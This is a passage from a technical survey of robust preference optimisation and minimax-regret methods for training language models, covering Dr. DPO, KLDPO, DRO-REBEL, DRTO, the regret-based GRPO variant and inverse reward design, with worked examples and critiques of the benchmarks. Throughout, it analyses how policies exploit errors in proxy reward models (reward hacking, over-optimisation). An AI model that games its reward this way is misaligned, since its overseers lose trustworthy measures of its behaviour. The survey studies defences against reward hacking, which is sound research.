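where $P$ is the distribution of the comparisons in the data. In training, each comparison gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta}$. For two comparisons with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the weights are about 2 and 0 at $\beta=0.1$, and 1.42 and 0.58 at the recommended $\beta=1$. The policy learns less from votes that it finds surprising, which are more likely to be mistakes.

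The minimum is reached at the most favourable distribution near the data, because a lower loss is better, although Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising for the worst case. Statisticians who discard outliers make the same optimistic choice.

They tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters and reversing up to 40% of the labels at random. Accuracy in the table is the share of held-out comparisons where the policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred response. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the policy's response over the dataset's preferred response.

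| Labels reversed | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: Dr. DPO | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO is more accurate by a similar amount in both rows. Wu and colleagues infer that the original data already contained wrong labels, though the method could also help for some other reason. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were wrong. Bad labels should not improve a policy, so differences of a few points in win rate may mean little.

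Random reversals are also the easiest kind of error to tolerate. If people prefer a response 73% of the time and 40% of votes are then reversed at random, it still wins 55% of the votes. The implied difference in reward shrinks from 1 to 0.19 but keeps its sign. But *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong. If most annotators reward padding, a correct vote against it is surprising, so Dr. DPO gives it less weight.

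### Users with different preferences

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLDPO, which is meant to train a policy that also suits people unlike the annotators. KLDPO takes the worst case over a KL set, so each comparison's weight is proportional to $e^{+\ell/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, the two comparisons in the earlier example get weights of 0.58 and 1.42, the reverse of Dr. DPO's. KLDPO therefore suits data where surprising votes come from a neglected group. When those votes are mistakes, Dr. DPO is more suitable.

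In some experiments, Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005. With this value, their formula gives a comparison 55 times the weight of one whose loss is only 0.02 lower.

Their other method, WDPO, uses a Wasserstein set. Suppose an opponent can move each comparison a small distance, as long as the root-mean-square distance is at most $\rho$. A small move raises a comparison's loss by at most the distance times the length of the loss's gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the opponent can raise the average loss by at most the second term in

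$$\mathbb E[\ell]+\rho\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2}$$

where $z$ is the comparison. WDPO minimises this sum, which favours policies whose loss changes little when the text changes slightly. Words can't change by small amounts, so the method needs a numerical representation of the text.

In a controlled test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preference labels from a reward that weighted fear at 0.9 and anger at 0.1. They then evaluated the model as weight shifted from fear to anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and much worse further away, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable.

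They also trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used a reward model called ArmoRM to score ten responses to each prompt, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest as a comparison. On standard benchmarks, KLDPO raised the 8-billion model's score for following instructions from 62% under DPO to between 72% and 75%, and its mathematics score from 3% to between 22% and 24%, but lowered its multistep reasoning score from 44% to between 34% and 36%. The 1-billion model scored 8% in mathematics after DPO, so DPO had probably damaged the 8-billion model, which makes KLDPO's mathematics gain less impressive.

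Sahu and Wells apply the same ambiguity sets to REBEL, an algorithm that turns policy optimisation into regression. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ gives two responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. REBEL then adjusts the policy so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference in their scores:

$$\ell=\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

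Here $\eta$ is the step size. DRO-REBEL replaces the average of these losses with a worst case. The Wasserstein version adds a gradient penalty, and the KL version reweights the pairs exponentially. The chi-squared version sorts the losses to find a threshold and ignores pairs whose loss falls below it.

They trained Llama models on ArmoRM's scores and tested them on Anthropic's dialogues, which they had not used in training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which training widened the policy's margin in favour of the preferred response.

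| | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The chi-squared version scores 3 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary REBEL, with reported uncertainties of 1.1 to 1.5 points on each figure. The scores measure how the policy ranks responses that other models wrote, not the quality of its own responses.

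DRO-REBEL might make an exploitable reward worse. At the start of each round $\pi=\pi_t$, so a pair's loss is the squared difference between its scores. If two pairs have differences of 1 and 2, their losses are 1 and 4, and the KL version with a temperature of 1 gives the second pair about 20 times the weight of the first. If the larger difference comes from an error in the reward model, that error has more influence than it would in ordinary REBEL. The theory's assumption that errors in the score differences average zero rules this out.

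The two groups also disagree about how much data robustness requires. For a simple class of policies, Xu and colleagues proved a bound under which halving the error in the learned parameters takes 16 times as many comparisons, against four times for DPO. Sahu and Wells proved a bound with a factor of four for the Wasserstein and KL versions of their method. They also found a gap in Xu and colleagues' proof, which applies bounds that hold for a policy fixed in advance to a policy chosen using the data. The optimizer's curse shows why that step needs justification.

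### New prompts and difficult passages

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, keep the reward model and optimise for the worst case in both stages of training. They limit the *total variation distance* between the worst-case distribution and the training distribution, the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. With a limit of 0.1 and a batch of ten comparisons, the worst case removes the comparison with the lowest loss and doubles the weight of the one with the highest. Training the reward model this way takes one extra calculation per batch.

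In the second stage, the opponent gives more weight to prompts where the policy's reward, after the KL penalty, is lowest. Mandal and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on two others. They report better results on average, with the clearest gains in reasoning.

The second stage treats the learned reward as correct. When the policy exploits a reward error on some prompt, it scores highly there, so the prompt gets less weight. This slows further exploitation of that error but doesn't reverse it, and training shifts towards raising the policy's score on other prompts.

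The weights also depend on the zero point of each prompt's reward scale, which can't be determined from the votes. If the reward model scored every response to coding questions 5 points higher, ordinary training would not change, but the robust method would give coding too little weight. Mandal and colleagues could avoid this by measuring each response's reward relative to the reference policy's average reward on the same prompt.

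A response can also go wrong in just one place. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, therefore apply worst-case optimisation to passages within responses. Their method, DRTO, builds on RTO, which rewards each token (a word or part of a word) according to how much more likely a DPO-trained policy is to produce it than the reference policy. RTO also adds a reward model's score at the end of the response.

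DRTO splits each response into at most eight passages, cutting at tokens to which the policy had given a probability below 5%. These tokens often mark the start of a new step in the reasoning. It then averages the usual reinforcement learning loss within each passage and minimises a worst case over passages. For the chi-squared version with a radius of 0.1, this worst case is the mean loss plus 0.32 standard deviations. A passage whose loss is two standard deviations above the mean gets a weight of 1.63, and one whose loss is two below gets 0.37.

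A passage's loss is high when it earned less reward than expected, so DRTO learns more from these passages than from those that earned more than expected. This slightly weakens the reinforcement of both passages that exploit the reward and passages that are actually good.

Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on other tests.

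| | RTO | DRTO, chi-squared | DRTO, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.2% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| The same problems in Spanish | 66.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 18.0% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% |

DRTO's largest gain is on school mathematics, which is closest to the training data. If DRTO worked by protecting against unfamiliar tests, we would expect the largest gains on the least familiar ones. However, when Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K's own problems, DRTO did no better than RTO, which fits their explanation. Each result comes from a single training run, and the 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to 22 problems.

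### Whose votes count

Reweighting individual comparisons protects a minority only if its votes happen to have high losses. Shyam Ramesh and colleagues protect groups directly in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). If $L_g(\pi)$ is the average DPO loss on the votes of group $g$, they solve

$$\min_\pi\max_g L_g(\pi)$$

They include the group in the prompt, so the policy can answer different groups differently. They report better results for the worst-off groups and smaller differences between groups.

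In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues work without group labels. They alternate between estimating which cluster each vote belongs to and fitting a reward model to each cluster. They then train a policy to maximise the lowest average reward it gets from any of these models.

Suppose 90% of users give response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, and the other 10% do the reverse. A policy that maximises the average reward always gives A, which leaves the minority with 0. If the policy can't tell the groups apart, the maximin policy gives each response half the time. This lowers the overall average from 0.9 to 0.5, which is also the average for each group. Maximin would choose the same policy if the minority were 1% of users, or if it consisted of annotators who had misread the instructions.

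The result depends on how the designer draws the groups. If the designer in this example divides users into two language groups, and 10% of each group prefers B, both groups favour A on average. The worst-group policy then always gives A, and the users who prefer B never get it. Smaller groups reduce this risk, but each has fewer votes, which makes its reward model noisier.

Worst-group methods also have a problem when some groups disagree internally more than others. If a group splits 55 to 45 on every comparison, no policy can bring its average loss below 0.688, whereas the minimum for a group that splits 95 to 5 is 0.199. A worst-group method keeps training on the divided group even when there is nothing left to learn from it, and its objective does not reward reducing the united group's loss below 0.688, which is barely better than chance. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss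 from its actual loss would fix this and turn the objective into minimax regret.

### Responses that nobody compared

DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody compared, and reweighting the comparisons doesn't prevent this. REBEL relies on the reward model's scores for these responses. A policy can therefore be robust to new users and prompts and still exploit errors on these responses.

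Testing whether a robust method delays over-optimisation requires tracking a gold reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues did this for ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues also plotted reward against KL divergence, using a sentiment classifier to score film reviews, but the curves in their main results are for ordinary DPO. Reversing 40% of the labels lowered the reward, and weakening the KL penalty didn't restore it. They also report that, after training on dialogues with 40% of labels reversed, the KL divergence was 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO, so Dr. DPO's higher win rate didn't come from moving further from the reference policy.

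The test with fear and anger uses a known true reward, but it varies users' preferences, not the amount of optimisation. In their benchmark tests, Xu and colleagues did train the 1-billion-parameter model with DPO for two, four and six passes through the data, and its mathematics score fell from 8% to 6%. They trained the robust versions for only two passes, so we can't tell whether those scores would also have fallen with more training. They leave reward hacking to future work.

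Jin and colleagues score models on problems with known answers, where errors in a reward model can't inflate the result. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, a model trained to imitate good solutions scored 40.5%, and one trained with DPO scored 24.1%, a drop they attribute to over-optimisation. DRTO with a KL set also scored 40.5%, but RTO, which doesn't optimise for a worst case, scored 37.8%. The robust objective therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the difference between DPO and DRTO.

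## Guarding against regret instead of low reward

Most of the methods so far evaluate a policy by the lowest reward it might earn. Savage's alternative evaluates it by its regret, which is how much more reward another policy could have earned under the same reward function. Researchers have used this rule to plan with uncertain rewards since at least 2009, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues used it to train a language model.

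### Planning with uncertain rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which they first presented in 2009, study planning problems where a user can say only roughly how good each action is in each situation. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $f$, so its expected reward under reward function $r$ is $r\cdot f$. Their rule is

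$$\min_f\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \max_g\ \big(r\cdot g-r\cdot f\big)$$

where $g$ is the occupancy measure of a rival policy. An imaginary opponent picks the reward function, and the rival is the best policy for it.

They used this rule to choose questions for the user. Each question asked whether one action's reward in one situation was above a certain number, and the answer halved the range of possible values. The program picked a reward that had a wide range and mattered a lot to the current policy or its strongest alternative. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this reduced the worst-case regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, although about two thirds of the original uncertainty remained. Policies chosen by maximin had much higher regret under the true rewards.

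A larger problem, allocating resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of situation and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the program had asked about 12% of the combinations, compared with 68% when it used maximin. Maximin can make learning the true rewards seem useless, but regret can be used to find the answers that could change the choice of policy. The simulated users always answered correctly, though, whereas human annotators sometimes make mistakes.

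### Why worst-case regret is hard to compute

In maximin problems where the opponent can set each step separately, a planner can work backwards from the last step. This doesn't work for regret because the policy and its rival must be compared under the same rewards. Suppose two delivery plans cross the same toll bridge, one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The toll is unknown but the same on both days, so it doesn't affect which plan is better. An opponent who could set it separately each day would make it high for one plan and low for the other, creating regret that cannot occur when the toll is the same.

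A policy's regret is easy to calculate when the environment is known. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that it is then the expected sum of the gaps in value between the best action and each action the policy takes. When the rewards are uncertain, all these gaps depend on the same unknown reward function.

Regan and Boutilier therefore alternate between two problems. They find the policy with the least regret against a short list of reward functions, then search for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret and add it to the list. They stop when no reward function gives the policy more regret than those already on the list. The search is the slow part because it involves choosing a reward function and a rival policy together, and their exact method was feasible only for small problems. A linear approximation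 was much faster, with an average error well below 10%.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a 2009 proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that finding the policy with the least worst-case regret is NP-hard. One approach is to list every policy that is best under some possible reward function, since regret is always measured against one of these. Oh and Kim's algorithm finds them in time proportional to their number, which can be very large.

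Minimising regret is also computationally hard when the environment is uncertain. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard by turning a logical formula into a planning problem. The policy's actions make each variable true or false, and each clause becomes a possible environment. Regret is zero in every environment only if the actions satisfy every clause. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising regret stays NP-hard even when the opponent can set the uncertainty separately for each situation and action, although planners can solve the maximin problem step by step in that case.

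### When regret leads to a different decision

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, find the same contrast for Wasserstein ambiguity sets. When the loss is the maximum of several linear functions, computing a decision's worst-case regret is NP-hard, but computing its worst-case loss is tractable. They also show when the extra computation is worthwhile.

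In one example, a shop buys newspapers for 0.10 and sells them for 2. It estimates that demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. If the shop maximises profit on a sample from this distribution, it orders 116.6 papers. Guarding against the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 10 lowers the order to 111.5. The larger order earns about 3.0 more if average demand is really 110, and only about 0.4 less if it is really 90. The shop is more likely to regret the cautious order because an unsold paper costs much less than a missed sale.

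In other problems, minimising worst-case regret gives the same decision as optimising for the estimated distribution. Suppose the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error. The regret of a guess is then its squared distance from the true mean. In a Wasserstein set, the true mean can lie equally far on either side of the estimated mean, so the estimated mean is the guess with the lowest worst-case regret, whatever the set's radius. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove a general version for strictly convex quadratic losses.

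Other researchers have objected that regret rules can become more optimistic as uncertainty grows. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that this is appropriate when the possible gains outweigh the possible losses, as with the newspapers, and that the rule becomes more cautious when the possible losses are larger.

*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) compares ordinary distributionally robust optimisation with minimax regret by how much worse a fitted model does than the best model for the new data. If the data can change only slightly, many simple methods are about equally good, including ordinary distributionally robust optimisation. For larger changes, the ordinary method can be worse than necessary by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions, while minimax regret achieves the best possible rate. A suitable penalty on the size of the coefficients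 also achieves that rate, so a designer may not need to minimise regret explicitly.

### Three responses to one prompt

Wang and colleagues avoid the general difficulty by treating each complete response as a single action and letting the policy choose its probabilities separately for each prompt. They count a reward function as close enough to the proxy if the absolute errors, summed over all responses, do not exceed a budget $\delta$.

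Let $\hat r_i$ be the proxy reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability. An opponent who wants the policy to regret not giving response $i$ can do no better than to raise that response's reward by the whole budget. The policy gains only the share $\pi_i$ of this increase, so its worst-case regret is

$$\max_i\ \Big\{\hat r_i-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j+\delta(1-\pi_i)\Big\}$$

If the opponent instead minimises the policy's average reward, it uses its whole budget $\delta$ to lower the reward of the policy's most likely response. The worst-case average is then $\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j-\delta\max_j\pi_j$.

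Suppose the proxy scores three responses 3, 2 and 0, and the budget is 3. If the policy always gives the first response, its worst-case average is $3-3=0$. Giving the first two equally often raises this to $2.5-1.5=1$, and giving all three equally often lowers it to $1.67-1=0.67$. Guarding against low reward therefore means giving the three responses with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

To minimise worst-case regret, the policy should make the regret for the first two responses equal. This requires $3-3\pi_1=2-3\pi_2$, so the policy should give the three responses with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The worst-case regret is then 1.33, compared with 2 for either the equal split or always giving the first response.

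Wang and colleagues call the general solution "water-filling". For some threshold $t$, every response except the top-scoring one gets the probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max\{\hat r_i-t,\,0\}}{\delta}$$

and the top response gets the rest. In the example, $t=1$. As the budget grows, the threshold falls and the policy includes more responses.

| Budget | Guarding against low reward | Guarding against regret |
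|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.17 |

Both policies spread probability more widely as the budget grows. The policy that guards against low reward always gives equal probability to the responses it includes, while the one that guards against regret still favours those with higher scores.

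With a very large budget, both rules approach equal probabilities for all possible responses, which for a language model would mean writing random text. The reference policy does not affect this uncertainty set, so the set treats a fluent answer and a random string as equally likely to have an error. The sum of errors also becomes very large if the proxy makes the same mistake on many responses. If it overrates a million long answers by 2 points each, the set contains the true reward only if the budget is at least two million.

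### A theorem for a proxy that ranks correctly

Which policy does better depends on the true rewards.

| True rewards | Always the first response | Guarding against low reward | Guarding against regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the true rewards of the first two responses, the regret policy earns $(r_1-r_2)/6$ more than the other robust policy, so it does better exactly when the proxy has ranked these two responses correctly. The second row lies within the uncertainty set, because the proxy's only error there is 3 points on one response.

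Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy ranks all the responses to a prompt correctly, the policy that guards against regret earns at least as much true reward as the one that guards against low reward. The regret policy puts at least as much probability on the top response, on the top two together, and so on down the ranking.

But if the proxy ranks every response correctly, the best policy always gives the top response, as in the first row. Neither kind of robustness is needed in that case, and the theorem shows only that guarding against regret sacrifices less than guarding against low reward. Optimising fully for the proxy lowers the true reward only if the proxy ranks some responses wrongly, and the theorem does not cover that case. In both rows of the table, guarding against regret falls between trusting the proxy and guarding against low reward.

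They also compare the two rules without assuming a correct ranking. Their bound on the true regret of the policy that guards against low reward depends on how often the best policy gives responses that the data hardly cover. For the policy that guards against regret, the bound depends on how much the best policy differs from its plausible rivals on such responses. If all the good policies give the same unfamiliar response equally often, the error in its estimated reward cancels out of the comparison. If they give different unfamiliar responses, the second bound can be larger than the first. Both bounds are upper limits, so a smaller one doesn't prove that a method performs better.

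### A bonus for neglected responses

Wang and colleagues can't list every possible response during training, so they turn the rule into a change in the reward. The worst-case regret comes from the response with the highest value of $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, and they add a bonus of $\delta$ to that response's score.

If the policy in the example always gives the first response, these values are 0, 2 and 0. The second response therefore gets the bonus, which changes the scores to 3, 5 and 0, and training moves the policy towards that response. If the policy gives the first two responses with equal probability, the values are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the first response gets the bonus. The worst-case regret is lowest when the policy gives the first response with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which makes the first two values equal.

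The bonus favours high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, as exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning do. Pessimistic methods, by contrast, lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. If a rare response has a high score because of an error in the reward model, the bonus helps the policy find it sooner.

The algorithm builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The response that should get the bonus may not be in the group. Wang and colleagues therefore use a "soft" objective, which divides the bonus among all possible responses instead of giving it to one. Each response's share is proportional to $e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is now a temperature, and is estimated from the group. The soft objective differs from the exact one by at most $\tau\log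 n$ for $n$ possible responses. This bound is very loose for a language model. With responses of 128 tokens, a vocabulary of about 150,000 and their temperature of 2, it is about 3,000 points of reward.

The probability of any complete response is tiny, so they rescale the probabilities within each group of $G$ responses to sum to one. If $\tilde\pi_k$ is the rescaled probability and $\tilde\delta$ the rescaled budget, response $k$ gets a bonus of

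$$\tilde\delta\,G\,w_k\tilde\pi_k,\qquad w_k\propto\frac{1}{\tilde\pi_k}\,e^{(\hat r_k-\tilde\delta\tilde\pi_k)/\tau}$$

where the weights $w_k$ sum to one. With a budget of 40 and 16 responses that have the same score and probability, each gets a bonus of 2.5. But if one of the 16 is a million times less likely than the others, it gets nearly all the weight, and every bonus falls below 0.0001. Two 128-token responses differ by nearly this much if their tokens have typical probabilities of 50% and 45%. By this formula, the bonus would often be too small to matter, and the method would be almost the same as ordinary GRPO.

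### A budget that grows with drift

A reward model tends to become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Wang and colleagues therefore let the budget grow with the KL divergence:

$$\tilde\delta=\tilde\delta_0+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

They justify this with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, whose bound on the policy's average error grows with the KL divergence. But this average is over the responses the policy gives, while the budget limits a sum over all possible responses. The bound therefore supports a growing budget but doesn't determine how large it should be.

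Wang and colleagues suggest setting the starting budget $\tilde\delta_0$ by comparing the proxy with a gold reward model on a small sample. In their experiments, they dropped this term, so training starts as ordinary GRPO. They set $\alpha$ to 10 and averaged the KL estimate over 20 updates. At a divergence of 32 nats, the budget would be about 320, eight times the fixed budget of 40 they used in other runs.

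The divergence here only changes the size of the bonus, and nothing pulls the policy back towards the reference policy as the usual KL penalty would. Wang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed proxy without correcting the proxy. They note that some recent reasoning models were trained without a KL penalty, but one of their two examples used rule-based rewards, which don't have a learned reward model's errors.

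### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on prompts from Anthropic's dialogues. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold reward model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds, and the table shows its largest improvement in gold reward over the initial policy.

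| Method | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 42 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 45 |
| Guarding against low reward | 0.79 | 33 |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older standard algorithm that uses a second network to predict rewards. BSPO and InfoRM are other researchers' methods for reducing over-optimisation.

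The soft regret method reached a higher gold reward than GRPO, though its proxy reward was lower (2.53 against 2.80). The version that gives the whole bonus to one response did worse than both GRPO and PPO, so guarding against regret was not enough by itself. A bonus of 40 would far outweigh differences of a few points in the proxy reward, so training would mostly reinforce one response in each group.

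Guarding against low reward did worst of all. This fits the claim that it is too cautious, but the best regret method differed in more than its objective. It had a growing budget and a soft bonus, while the low-reward method used a fixed budget. The gap between 0.79 and 1.43 therefore can't be due to regret alone.

### Why other methods did better in their own papers

The ensembles may have done poorly because their reward models were weak. Wang and colleagues built them from five small language models such as DistilBERT, all smaller than the proxy that GRPO used. An ensemble of weak reward models can lose to one stronger model even if combining them helps. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles beat single reward models of the same size.

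Wang and colleagues also changed the KL penalty, setting it to zero for every method. This treats the methods alike, but it removes a part that some of them were designed to work with. As Zhang and colleagues note, researchers had used ensembles in addition to a KL penalty, and Coste and colleagues' cautious rules needed one to eliminate over-optimisation in reinforcement learning.

BSPO has the same problem. Juntao Dai and four colleagues introduced it in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). It estimates which tokens could plausibly occur in the training data's responses and gives a low value to all others. Their algorithm also includes a KL penalty in the reward, which they describe as compatible with this technique. Wang and colleagues removed the penalty and treated tokens as unsupported, with a value of −15, when a small model gave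 them a probability below one in ten thousand.

The benchmark's version of InfoRM differs even more from the original. Yuchun Miao and colleagues proposed the method in *InfoRM* (2024). In the version they described in 2025, InfoRM is itself the reward model, trained to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. Wang and colleagues instead kept their ordinary proxy as the main reward and used a small InfoRM model only to calculate a penalty. The policy could therefore still exploit the proxy's mistakes, so the result of 0.87 is weak evidence of how well training on InfoRM's own scores would work.

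Tuning may also have favoured the regret method. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of $\alpha$ and temperature for its soft version with a growing budget, but they don't describe a similar search for any other method. They chose an $\alpha$ of 10, the largest they tried, so a larger value might work better. For the ensemble that penalises variance, they report only one penalty strength, 1, which is ten times the value in one of Coste and colleagues' analyses.

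The gold reward model labelled the proxy's training data, helped choose the regret method's settings and measured the final results. It never directly rewarded the policy, but settings chosen for a high gold score may not work as well for human judges. Each peak is the highest of about 60 measurements during training. A designer without a gold reward model would not know when to stop training, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods can get worse after drifting too far.

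They repeated the benchmark with two other proxies. Over-optimisation was more severe with the proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs. With the one that agreed on 95.2%, the methods' gold rewards were much closer together, and the regret method's advantage was less visible.

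## Choosing the uncertainty set and what happens when it is wrong

The guarantees of robust optimisation hold only if the true reward lies in the uncertainty set. Designers can't check this directly, because they can't observe the true reward during training.

Getting the size of the uncertainty set slightly wrong often does limited harm. With the three responses that the proxy scored 3, 2 and 0, and an error budget of 3, a policy that gives the first two equally often has a guaranteed average reward of 1. If the proxy's errors add up to 5 instead, the average can fall to 0, because each extra unit of error lowers it by at most half a unit. The harm is harder to limit when the set leaves out an entire kind of error.

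### Robustness around a poor estimate

Yakov Ben-Haim, who also wrote the lecture notes on the optimizer's curse, developed a method that does not require the designer to fix the size of the set. *Info-gap decision theory* starts from an estimate and a lowest acceptable reward $c$, and asks how wrong the estimate can be before an option stops being acceptable. If $\mathcal U(h)$ contains every reward function within distance $h$ of the estimate, the robustness of option $a$ is

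$$\hat h(a)=\max\Big\{h:\ \min_{r\in\mathcal U(h)} r(a)\ge c\Big\}$$

and the designer picks the most robust option. Consider again option A, with an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 2, and option B, with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 0.5. If the designer needs a reward of at least 1, A can tolerate an error of one standard error and B an error of two, so B is better. If the designer needs 1.8, A can tolerate 0.6 standard errors and B only 0.4.

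The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has argued that info-gap theory is Wald's maximin rule under another name. Suppose the designer chooses an option and a distance $h$, and nature then chooses a reward function in $\mathcal U(h)$. The payoff is $h$ if the option is acceptable under that reward function and minus infinity if it isn't. Maximin applied to this game picks the same option as info-gap theory.

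His more serious objection is that tolerance of errors near a bad estimate is poor evidence of how an option will perform. Ben-Haim recommends the method for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the estimate is 10. Option C is acceptable if the quantity is at most 20, and option D is acceptable unless the quantity is between 12 and 13. C tolerates an error of 10 and D an error of only 2, so C ranks higher under info-gap theory. But D is acceptable across 99% of the range, compared with 20% for C.

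Ben-Haim has replied that $h$ has no upper limit, so the analysis isn't confined to values near the estimate, and that his method, unlike maximin, doesn't need a known worst case. He also proved theorems giving conditions under which the more robust option is more likely to be acceptable. Normally distributed errors meet these conditions for A and B, where robustness of one and two standard errors corresponds to an 84% and 98% probability of being acceptable.

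The lack of an upper limit doesn't help in the example of C and D, because the calculation for D stops at the first failure and never counts the good results beyond 13. The theorems are a better defence, but their conditions require knowing how distance from the estimate relates to probability. That is hard to know for a proxy reward, because an optimised policy tends to produce responses where the proxy's errors are large.

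### Treating the proxy as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues used the proxy itself as evidence about the true reward in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assumed that a designer picks a proxy because it leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer has in mind. Let $w$ be the weights that the true reward puts on some known features, $\tilde w$ the weights in the proxy, and $\phi(\tilde w)$ the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. The probability of choosing this proxy is then

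$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\ \propto\ e^{\beta\,w\cdot\phi(\tilde w)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks good proxies. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over true rewards. The calculation requires a sum over every proxy the designer might have chosen, which they approximated. The agent then draws a sample of reward functions from the distribution and chooses the plan whose worst reward in the sample is highest.

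"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wanted the agent to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but forgot about lava, which appeared in none of the training maps. Because lava never affected behaviour in training, the designer's choice of proxy contains no information about lava's weight in the true reward, and the agent remains as uncertain about that weight as before. An agent that took the proxy literally would cross lava in the test maps, while the cautious agent mostly went around it.

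Suppose each ordinary step has a reward of −1. The direct route takes three ordinary steps and crosses two squares of lava, and a detour takes nine ordinary steps. Under a proxy that gives lava a weight of 0, the direct route scores −3 and the detour scores −9. If lava's weight could be anything from −10 to 10, the direct route could score as low as −23, so the agent takes the detour.

The method also helps when two measurements agree in training but differ later. If two sensors always give the same reading in training, a proxy that relies on the first is equally good evidence for any weights $(v, 1-v)$ on the two sensors. Suppose one plan later scores 10 on the first sensor and 0 on the second, while another scores 6 on both. With $v$ between 0 and 1, the first plan could be worth as little as 0, while the second is worth 6 for any $v$, so the agent picks the second.

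However, the agent would avoid a harmless bridge for the same reason it avoids lava. The method also needs a feature that distinguishes the new hazard, because if lava looks exactly like dirt, the agent will treat it as dirt. The agent also becomes more cautious as it draws more samples, because the worst of a larger sample tends to be lower. The number of samples therefore sets the size of the uncertainty set as well as the amount of computation.

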